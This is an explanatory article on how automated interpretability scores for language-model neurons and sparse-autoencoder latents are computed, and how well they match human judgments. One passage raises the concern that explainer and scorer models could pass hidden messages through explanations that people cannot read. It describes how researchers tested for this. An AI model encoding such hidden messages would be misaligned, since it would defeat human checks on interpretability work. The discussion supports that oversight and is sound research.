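# Do language-model interpretability scores agree with human judgments of features?

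## What is a feature's interpretability score, and why compare it with human judgment?

An interpretability score is a number that estimates how well a short description captures the behaviour of one component inside a language model. Researchers want to know what each component does, but a large model has too many for people to examine one at a time. They therefore have a language model write a description of each component, then have a model use that description to predict when the component will be active. The better the predictions, the higher the score. Because this process can run without any human involvement, several groups have checked the scores against human judgments of the same components.

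### Neurons, latents and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value per token. If a neuron's value is high on "Paris", "Rome" and "Lima" and near zero elsewhere, a natural guess is that it has to do with capital cities.

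Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works because most properties are absent most of the time. A passage is rarely both an HTTP request and Korean prose, so one neuron can help represent both with little confusion.

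Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several properties. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example without superposition, in which a single on-off neuron helps a network predict the next token, and that token depends on which of four mutually exclusive properties the text has. If the neuron fires for only one property, the network gets that case right and otherwise guesses among three candidates, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two properties, the network always guesses between two candidates, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that responds to two properties.

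A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to pull such mixtures apart. It takes the activations at one token, written **x**, and rebuilds them as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that direction is present at this token, and **b** is a constant offset. In the standard form (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*), training reduces the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ. The penalty keeps nearly all the fᵢ at zero for any given token. Each unit i is a latent, and the full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary. "Feature" means any neuron or latent that somebody is trying to interpret, although many papers use it only for latents.

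Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would not have found an Arabic unit.

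### The explainer and the scorer

Someone still has to work out what each latent responds to. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the researchers did this by hand, scoring 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team calls the work labour-intensive, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents.

Dictionaries have since grown considerably. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 262,000 latents, each for a single location in a model. Developers now release SAEs for many locations at once. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), for example, describes a set from Google that covers every layer and sublayer of five models. *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that the earlier Gemma Scope dictionaries expose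 millions of latents that need automated description.

The automated method predates most of these dictionaries. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI devised it for neurons and described it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method in terms of three roles. The subject model is the one whose neurons are being explained. The explainer, another language model, is given text and a neuron's activations on it, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. The scorer uses that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on some text, and the score measures how close the predictions are to the actual activations.

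In their version for latents, Paulo and colleagues pass 10 million tokens of text through the subject model and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens, and show the passages to the explainer. One latent was active in passages that included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. The scorer is then given this description and a mix of passages, and has to distinguish those that activate the latent from those that do not, such as one about frozen pizzas and snacks.

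The scorer must predict from the explanation alone, because the test would be worthless if it saw the latent's true activations. Methods differ in what the scorer predicts. In SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, it predicts which unseen passages activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of passages the scorer classifies correctly.

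Much of the method's appeal is its low cost. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier automated methods. Human evaluation costs far more. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied neurons in image models and estimated that fully checking one explanation for one neuron, with three paid raters per image, would cost about $600. The researchers found ways to cut this about 150-fold, to about $4, but at that rate checking 1.5 million latents would still cost $6 million.

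### Is the score about the explanation or the feature?

People use these scores to judge both how good a particular explanation is and how understandable the feature itself is, regardless of what anyone has written about it. These can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

A latent might activate on month words when they are people's names, as in "April laughed", "a letter from June" and "August's sister". Anyone who read twenty varied passages would see the pattern. But if the explainer happens to be given passages mostly from novels, it might write "scenes from fiction". Suppose the scorer then gets ten new passages, five that activate the latent and five that don't, with one passage from a novel in each group. Following the explanation, the scorer picks the two novels. It is right about one activating passage and four non-activating ones, so it gets five out of ten, no better than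 chance. With the explanation "month words used as first names", a competent scorer would get all ten right. The score rises because the explanation is better, even though the latent is the same and was just as clear before.

The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean could easily get the same low score, but in this case the problem is the neuron itself, because no short phrase covers what it does. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

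Paulo and colleagues found a real example, a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its effect is easy to describe, but the passages that activate it have no simple description, because it is active wherever a word about reputation might plausibly come next. Judged by its inputs, it scored 0.6 on a task where guessing scores about 0.5.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that scoring a latent through an explanation assumes that any understandable latent has a meaning that fits into a few words, which they doubt. They define a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell passages that activate it from passages that do not. Someone might manage that from examples alone and still be unable to write a good description. OpenAI raises the possibility that some neurons represent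 a single concept that people have no word for, or do not understand at all. Under Paulo and Belrose's definition, a concept without a word could still count as interpretable, but one that nobody can grasp could not, even if it played an orderly role in the network.

### Correlation in plain words

Most of the evidence comparing interpretability scores with human judgments is reported as a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely paired numbers from two lists follow a straight line. Each number is converted to the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) it lies above or below its own list's average. The two results in each pair are multiplied, and the correlation is the average of these products. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the pairs lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman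 correlation is the same calculation on ranks, with the smallest number in each list replaced by 1, the next by 2 and so on, so it depends only on how similarly the two lists order the items.

Say a feature's true activations on five tokens are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a scorer predicts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The predictions rank the tokens in the correct order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.88, because the last prediction is far too low.

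Researchers use correlation in two ways. They can correlate a single feature's predicted activations with its true activations, token by token, which gives that feature's score. They can also correlate the scores of many features with the ratings people gave those features, which measures how well the scorer agrees with people. A constant difference doesn't change either correlation, so a model that rates every feature 20 points lower than people do still correlates perfectly with them.

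### Why people are the standard

Researchers have asked people to do different tasks. Bricken and colleagues' annotator used a 14-point rubric that covered confidence in an interpretation, how well it fit the feature's activations and the feature's effects on the model's output, and how specific it was. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the researchers rated five explanations of a neuron from 1 to 5 and chose the best. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators did the same task as the models on 30 latents, explaining them and then making 450 predictions each.

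Interpretability scores are worth comparing with human judgment, even though the scorer's predictions are objectively right or wrong, partly because models both write and use the explanations. An explanation could in principle carry information from explainer to scorer in a form that means little to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern steganography, or hidden messages, and note that Bills and colleagues tested for it by checking whether people also prefer the explanations that score well.

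Another reason to compare scores with human judgment is that interpretability is meant to help people understand the network. Bricken and colleagues remark that "delegating the understanding of AI to AI may not be fully satisfying", and write that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard, and hold that model evaluators are valid only so far as their judgments correlate strongly with people's.

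But human raters make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say whether images contained a given concept. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even though the concepts were deliberately clear ones such as "lizard". At that error rate, most marks for a rare concept would be wrong. If 100 images in 10,000 show a lizard, a rater will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others, so only about one mark in sixteen is right. Using several raters per image would remove most of these errors but cost several times as much.

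Even careful experts can misjudge features. According to Bricken and colleagues, many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when researchers look only at the passages that activate them most, but other meanings appear in passages that activate them less. Oikarinen and colleagues criticize earlier crowd studies of explanations for showing raters only those top examples. Experts can also miss a meaning that is there, as Bricken's team did with some latents that made sense only after a longer look. Experts also don't fully agree with one another. When two researchers independently rated interpretations of 40 latents for *From Input to Output* (2026), the Spearman correlation between their ratings was 0.865, which is high but allows for disagreement on individual latents.

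How much this weakens human judgment as a standard depends on which of the two targets we want to measure. We can test whether an explanation predicts a feature's activations by comparing the predictions with the recorded activations. A person is then just another predictor, quite possibly a worse one than the model. But testing whether people can understand the feature requires human judgment. If several people study a fair sample of passages and can't make sense of the feature, it is not understandable to them, even if a language model predicts it perfectly. Noisy ratings are then a reason to use more raters and better samples, and an automated score can't replace human judgment as the standard.

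## How does a language model score a feature?

Depending on the method, the scorer predicts a number for every token, a yes or no for each passage, or which of five passages doesn't belong.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues used a simulator, which is a scorer that predicts an activation for every token. They rescaled the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, then gave the simulator the explanation, some worked examples from other neurons, and the test passage with one token per line. For each token, the simulator assigned a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation was the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If the simulator puts 50% on 0, 30% on 5 and 20% on 10, the predicted activation is 3.5.

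The researchers put the tokens from all the test passages into one list and compute a single Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\;\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here aₜ is the true activation at token t, sₜ is the simulated activation, and bars denote averages over the whole list. Pooling the tokens matters because the feature never activates in many passages, and correlation is undefined for a list of identical numbers.

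EleutherAI discusses scoring using the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer described this latent only as "the word 'stop'", and the test consists of two invented four-word passages, with each word counted as one token.

| Token | They | won't | stop | singing | the | bus | stop | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
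| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The averages are 1.25 and 2. In the numerator, the first "stop" contributes 8.75 × 6 = 52.5, the second contributes −1.25 × 6 = −7.5, and the other six tokens contribute 2.5 each, for a total of 60. The two sums of squares are 87.5 and 96. The score is 60 / √(87.5 × 96), or about 0.65.

Predicting 8 instead of 10 did not lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. The score is below 1 only because of the bus stop in the second passage. If that passage had been "the bus was late", the same explanation would have scored 1. EleutherAI similarly criticizes simulation for rewarding recall, the share of true activations that the scorer finds, more than precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A simulator that marks every "stop" can still score highly if few of the test passages use the word in a sense that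 doesn't activate the feature.

An explanation unrelated to the feature should score about 0, and Paulo and colleagues measured a median of −0.02 for random explanations. Sometimes the scorer predicts the same value everywhere, usually 0, which leaves the correlation undefined. Bricken and colleagues count those cases as 0.

A score above zero doesn't show that the SAE learned anything, however. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which proposes a type of SAE called JumpReLU, reports simulation scores from Gemini Flash for 1,000 latents per dictionary, including those of an SAE with random weights. The random SAE's latents scored markedly worse than those of the trained SAEs, but their average was still clearly above zero.

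Scores are often low. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five latents of one dictionary, which scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object". Of the GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI scored, only about one in 300 reached 0.8.

Simulation also uses many tokens. The more efficient method puts the whole passage into one prompt, with the word "unknown" after each token, and reads the probabilities the model would give to numbers in place of each "unknown". But companies with closed models often don't provide these probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as their simulator for this reason, although GPT-4 wrote the explanations. Without the probabilities, the simulator needs a separate prompt for every token. For 100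 passages, Paulo and colleagues estimate about 105,000 input tokens per feature with the single-prompt method and 497,000 with the token-by-token method. Asking for a yes or no on each passage takes about 17,000.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting a latent's exact activation values adds little to predicting when it is active. A latent is almost always at zero, so someone who knew only when it was active, and guessed its average active value each time, would capture most of the variance. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate activating passages from the rest.

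In detection, the scorer gets the explanation and five shuffled passages with no tokens marked, and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the explanation is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The correct answer is 1 for a passage about the Patriots' tight end and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer doesn't have to say which token activates the latent.

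Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scorer gets passages with some tokens marked by brackets, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A single wrong token makes the marking wrong. In the first version, from EleutherAI, all seventy test passages activated the latent. Fifty had their active tokens marked. The other twenty had randomly chosen inactive tokens marked, matching the average number of active tokens per passage. The scorer did badly on these twenty, which worried the researchers, since random tokens ought to be easy to reject.

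An explanation can score well on one task and badly on the other because the tasks test different things. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer recognized a marked "is" as the right kind of token. It scored only 0.43 on detection because sentences with linking verbs are very common and the explanation was too vague about which ones activate the latent.

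Fuzzing can also be too easy. Another latent, explained as web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Simulation required predicting which parts of an address activate the latent, whereas in fuzzing most of the wrongly marked tokens were outside web addresses.

Researchers turn the yes-or-no answers into a number in several ways, and the chance level depends on which they use. EleutherAI's detection test had 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, which averages the scorer's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on non-activating passages. Always answering "yes" gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, as does always answering "no" or, on average, flipping a coin. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 passages of each kind,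 which makes plain and balanced accuracy the same.

Paulo and Belrose report F1 for both tasks. It combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 has no fixed chance level. On EleutherAI's mix of passages, always answering "yes" gives a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.83. If "yes" is correct for half the passages, the same strategy gives an F1 of 0.67. Always answering "no" gives 0 on either mix. An F1 of 0.7 could therefore be good or poor, depending on the mix.

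When the scorer gives a probability with each answer, researchers can instead compute the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly picked activating passage gets a higher probability than a randomly picked non-activating one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, regardless of the proportion of activating passages.

These chance levels are averages, and scores for individual latents vary around them. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random explanations, the median score was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, but a quarter of the fuzzing scores were above 0.57. With real explanations, the medians were about 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

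### Embedding and surprisal scoring

Two other methods don't require the scorer to answer a question. One is embedding scoring, which uses an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Paulo and colleagues embed the explanation as a search query, embed the test passages, and measure the cosine similarity between the query and each passage. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the AUC for picking out the activating passages by their similarity to the query, so chance is 0.5.

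A model with 400 million parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion. Scoring 100,000 features by embedding would cost about $50, compared with $588 for detection with the open model Llama 70b. The drawback is that the similarity depends on the whole passage. One feature is active on words such as "plus", and its explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator correctly identified "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, and the feature scored 0.73 on simulation. It scored 0.43 on embedding, below chance, because the sentence isn't similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

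A latent can also score high on embedding and low on simulation. One that was explained as words of direction and movement scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words.

Surprisal scoring asks whether the explanation makes a passage easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of passage x twice, once after the explanation z and once after a stock description z₀, "Various unrelated sentences":

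$$\log p(x\mid z) - \log p(x\mid z_0)$$

A good explanation should raise the probability of activating passages more than it raises the probability of other passages. The score is again an AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 explanations. The Spearman correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. Embedding and surprisal had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. The methods thus seem to range from testing the exact token to testing the general subject of the passage, and a feature's rank can change a lot depending on the method.

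### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose score a latent without using an explanation. They sort the latent's activating passages by how strongly they activate it, split them into ten equal groups, or deciles, and pick one decile at random. They draw four passages from that decile and add an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one. The model gets the five 32-token passages as a numbered list and has to give the intruder's number, so guessing is right 20% of the time.

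Brackets mark the active tokens in the four activating passages. In the intruder, they mark a similar number of random tokens, so that missing brackets don't reveal the answer. Control tests would have to determine whether other cues remain. The latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles.

Drawing all four passages from one decile lets the researchers see how clear the latent is at each level of activation. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest.

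Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent only signalled whether one property was present, strongly and weakly activating passages would look alike, and the model would stay near the 20% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70b reached 51% when four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest. It fell to about 13%, worse than guessing, when the four came from the weakest decile and the intruder from the strongest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not simple on-off signals with a single meaning.

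This method uses no explanation, so a bad one can't lower the score, as "scenes from fiction" did for the month-name latent. But the intruder is usually about something quite different, so the model may need only a rough idea of the latent. For the "stop" latent, it could pick the passage with no marked "stop" without identifying the "don't" or "won't" that comes before the word in all the others. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has identified exactly what activates the latent.

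### Scoring what a feature does to the output

The methods so far all test which text activates a feature, but an explanation can pass such tests without describing how the feature affects the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took the GPT-4 explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and tested whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that refer to the stated concept, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the stated concept.

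Bills and colleagues had a method for this from the start, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. The researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, run the model, and see how far its next-token probabilities move:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with simulated activations}}{\text{average change with the neuron fixed at its mean}}$$

The score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to quantify the change in the model's output. The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as replacing them with the neuron's mean activation. Running this for every neuron takes a lot of compute, so the OpenAI team mostly relied on the correlation score, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

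Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, tests an explanation of a latent's effect. They cut a passage off at the first token that activates the latent, then have the model generate up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the latent turned up. The score is the increase in the log probability that a second model assigns to the explanation when given the altered continuation instead of the normal one. An explanation unrelated to the effect should score about 0.

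A very strong push can make any latent look interpretable, because the model then produces the same output every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only when the pushes change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. In these comparisons, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better, so the latent for words about reputation is probably not the only exception.

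In a simpler test of output, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude a latent's explanation and a list of tokens, and asked which tokens the latent should make more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were ones the latent does promote and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons.

### How the choice of passages changes the score

The bus stop example showed that a single test passage can move a score from 0.65 to 1. How researchers choose passages affects real scores just as much. A latent may be active on one token in a thousand, or one in a million, so a small random sample of text may contain no activations.

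Bills and colleagues dealt with this by mixing random passages with those that activate a neuron most strongly. Cunningham and colleagues did the same for latents. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and found the 20 with the highest activations. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five of these. GPT-3.5 then simulated the latent on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. When they used only random fragments, the scores fell significantly, although latents still scored higher than the alternatives they had tested. They think random fragments would be the better test given enough text, but that samples this small underestimate the true correlation.

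Bricken and colleagues point out that a sparse latent is at zero in most random passages, so a test that mixes top-activating and random passages mainly checks whether the scorer can tell very strong activations from none. The test includes few weak or moderate activations, which often show a feature's other meanings. OpenAI accordingly claims only that a score of 0.8 means the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

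Bricken's team instead sampled the whole range. They divided each latent's activations into intervals by strength and tested Claude on 60 passages of nine tokens, 540 predictions in all:

- 6 passages from the strongest interval
- 2 from each of 12 weaker intervals
- 10 random passages
- 20 in which the tokens that most activate the latent appear in other contexts

Broad explanations are most likely to fail on the last group. If a latent is active on "the" only in writing about machine learning, the passages in this group contain "the" in other kinds of writing, so the explanation "the word 'the'" will fail on them. The researchers used Spearman correlation, though Pearson gave nearly the same results.

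Such a sample contains far more activations than ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each passage by how common its kind is, a method they call importance scoring. Nearly all the weight then went to the random passages, where the latents are almost never active. As a result, a latent could score well if the scorer almost always predicted zero, and a few false alarms could ruin the score of an otherwise good explanation.

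Balanced accuracy is a fair way to compare explanations, but an explanation with a high score can still be unreliable for searching real text. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in 1,000, and its explanation lets a scorer recognize all of those while wrongly accepting 1% of the others. Balanced accuracy is then 0.995. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would accept 100 that activate the latent and 999 that don't, so about nine in ten of its positive answers would be wrong.

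Paulo and colleagues also sample the whole range, but they take ten passages from each decile. Deciles contain equal numbers of passages, whereas Bricken's intervals cover equal ranges of strength. Most latents have many weak activations and few strong ones, so sampling by decile selects a larger share of weak ones.

Their sampling exposed a problem that a test on only the top passages would have hidden. One latent's strongest passages were about buffers, as in barriers or chemical solutions. An explainer that read only those passages wrote a neat explanation about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. An explainer that read passages from the whole range also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its clumsier explanation scored 0.93. For another latent, the top passages led to the better explanation. That explanation was about food and leftovers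 and scored 0.89, while the one from the whole range was vague, mentioned prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54.

The choice of non-activating passages also matters, because random ones seldom resemble the activating ones and so rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI suggests taking them from "neighbours", latents in the same dictionary with similar directions, since passages that activate a neighbour should resemble those that activate the latent being scored. EleutherAI also tried the reverse task, in which a model read the explanation and wrote ten texts that ought to activate the latent, and the researchers counted how many did. For a significant fraction of explanations, the texts failed to activate the latent, perhaps because the explanation left out some necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples.

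### The SAEBench protocol

Many comparisons between dictionaries use the same form of detection. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) samples 1,000 latents from each SAE, excluding any that are never active, and records their activations on 2 million tokens of text. GPT-4o-mini both writes and scores the explanations.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives the procedure in detail. For each latent, the program collects windows of 21 tokens in three ways:

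- 12 top windows, around the latent's highest activations
- 7 importance-weighted windows, which it draws from the remaining activations with a probability proportional to their strength
- 10 random windows

GPT-4o-mini writes the explanation from 10 top and 5 importance-weighted windows, with the active tokens marked. The test uses the other 14 windows: 2 top, 2 importance-weighted and 10 random, shuffled and with no tokens marked. The scorer lists the numbers of the windows it predicts will activate the latent, or answers "None". A window counts as activating if the latent's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its highest activation in the top windows. The latent's score is the fraction of the 14 windows that the scorer classifies correctly.

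The chance level of 0.5 is misleading for plain accuracy here. A scorer that flipped a coin for each window would average 0.5, but one that always answered "None" could score 10/14, or about 0.71, without using the explanation. If none of the 10 random windows activates the latent, which is likely for a rare latent, this scorer would get all 10 right and miss only the other 4. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

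A scorer that outputs "None" every time gets about 0.71, so a score of 0.71 can mean that the explanation was no help. With no false alarms, only four higher scores are possible, 0.79, 0.86, 0.93 and 1, one for each activating window the scorer finds. An explanation that fits the two top windows but neither of the weaker ones gets 12/14, or 0.86, which looks good even though the scorer missed half of the activating windows. The average over many latents can take finer values, but its baseline is still about 0.71. For a latent that is active often, some random windows will activate it and the baseline will be lower, so the same score can mean different things for common and rare latents.

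### The methods side by side

The chance values below are for a scorer or an explanation that carries no information about the feature.

| Method | Needs an explanation? | Level | Chance value | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes | Token | About 0 (correlation) | Explanations that are too broad, when the test has few near misses; weak activations, when it uses top and random passages |
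| Detection | Yes | Passage | 0.5 (balanced accuracy or AUC); F1 varies with the mix | Which token activates the feature |
| Detection as in SAEBench | Yes | Passage | 0.5 for coin flips; about 0.71 for always "None" | Weak activations, with only two importance-weighted windows per latent |
| Fuzzing | Yes | Marked tokens in a passage | 0.5 (balanced accuracy or AUC); F1 varies with the mix | The context a token needs; fine distinctions between neighbouring tokens |
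| Embedding scoring | Yes | Passage | 0.5 (AUC) | Patterns in single words or grammar that don't affect the passage's overall meaning |
| Surprisal scoring | Yes | Passage | 0.5 (AUC) | Which token activates the feature |
| Intruder detection | No | Passage, with tokens marked | 20% | The exact boundary of the feature; whether anyone can put its meaning into words |
| Intervention scoring | Yes, of the feature's effect | Generated text | About 0 (change in log probability) | Which text activates the feature |

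## What would show that a score agrees with human judgment?

A score can agree with human judgment in several ways. People and the scorer may give the same verdicts on single passages, prefer the same explanation of a feature, find the same average difference between two groups of features, or put individual features in the same order. Using the score to rank features by how understandable they are requires the last kind of agreement, which can be missing even when the other three hold.

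### Four kinds of agreement

A person and a model can agree on most passages and still rank features in opposite orders. Suppose each reads 20 passages for each of three features and judges whether each passage activates the feature. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) On feature A, the person is always right and the model makes two mistakes. On B, both make the same single mistake. On C, the model is always right and the person makes two mistakes. They give the same answer on 56 of 60 passages, or 93%, but the person scores 100%, 95% and 90% on the three features, while the model scores 90%, 95% and 100%. Agreement is high because most passages are easy, but the ranking depends on the few hard ones.

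Agreement about explanations can also leave the order of features wrong. Here two explanations of each feature get a score, and people rate them from 1 to 5:

| Feature | Score, explanation 1 | Score, explanation 2 | Human rating, explanation 1 | Human rating, explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |

Explanation 1 scores higher every time, and people prefer it every time, so a researcher could safely use the score to choose between explanations, or between prompts for the explainer. But A scores highest, while people rank it lowest. This could happen if A's passages were easy to tell apart under almost any explanation.

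Group averages are more forgiving still, because errors on individual features can cancel out. Take two dictionaries of three latents each, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Dictionary 1 | Average | Dictionary 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90, 60, 30 | 60 | 80, 50, 20 | 50 |
| People | 30, 60, 90 | 60 | 20, 50, 80 | 50 |

Dictionary 1 is better by 10 points on both the score and the human judgments, but across the six latents the correlation between the two is −0.92. The score would therefore be useful for choosing a dictionary but misleading for choosing which latents to read.

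A correlation across individual features directly tests whether the score ranks features in the same order as people do, but it can be high even when the model and people judge individual passages differently. A person and a model could each get 15 of 20 passages right but miss different ones, so anyone who wants a model to check particular passages should also measure agreement on passages.

### Same task or direct rating

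In a same-task comparison, people do the same task as the scorer. Paulo and Belrose did intruder detection themselves on 105 latents that models also scored. Because people, unlike the models, remember earlier sets of five passages from the same latent, Paulo and Belrose shuffled the latents so that the same one seldom came up many times in a row.

A high correlation in a same-task comparison means that the features people find hard are also hard for the model, so the model can replace people on that task. It doesn't show that the task measures understanding, since people and the model may both spot intruders with only a rough idea of the feature.

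In a rating comparison, people rate the feature or the explanation directly, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. If they saw a fair sample of passages, a high correlation between the ratings and the score is better evidence that the score tracks what people mean by a clear feature or a good explanation. But ratings of explanations can't show that a score tracks how understandable the features are.

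A low correlation with human ratings is hard to diagnose. The scorer may be bad at its task, the task may measure something other than what people rated, or people may have rated how sensible an explanation sounded without checking it against the passages. A low correlation in a same-task comparison has fewer possible causes, because people and the scorer answered the same question. The two kinds of result are also hard to compare with each other, as Paulo and Belrose caution when comparing their own correlation with those from earlier work on SAEs.

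### Reliability, validity and attenuation

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated under equivalent conditions. Validity is how well it tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is human understanding of a feature. The number of letters in an explanation, for example, is a perfectly reliable measurement but presumably has almost no validity. Agreement between raters is evidence only of reliability, because two people can misread a feature in the same way. When two people did intruder detection on the same 40 latents for Paulo and Belrose, their scores correlated at 0.87, even though each latent came with only three to five sets of passages.

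As a number, reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that comes from real differences between features, and the rest is noise. It equals the correlation we would expect between two repeat measurements. Low reliability weakens a measurement's correlation with everything else, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{human}}}$$

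Here R is the reliability of each measurement, and the true correlation is the one we would see without noise. Independent noise doesn't change how the two measurements vary together on average, but it widens the spread of each. Correlation divides by those spreads, so noise pulls it toward zero.

If an automated score has a reliability of 0.8 and human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the square root of their product is 0.69. That is the expected correlation between the two even if the score tracks human judgment perfectly. A true correlation of 0.9 would show up as 0.62, which looks mediocre if it is compared with 1 instead of 0.69.

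More raters raise this ceiling. Averaging k equally reliable raters increases reliability from R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), so three raters would raise it from 0.6 to 0.82, and the ceiling would rise from 0.69 to 0.81. Testing people on more sets of passages per latent also helps. People in Paulo and Belrose's main comparison saw 10 to 20 sets per latent. If a person's long-run accuracy is 60%, their measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points after 15 sets and about 5 points after 100.

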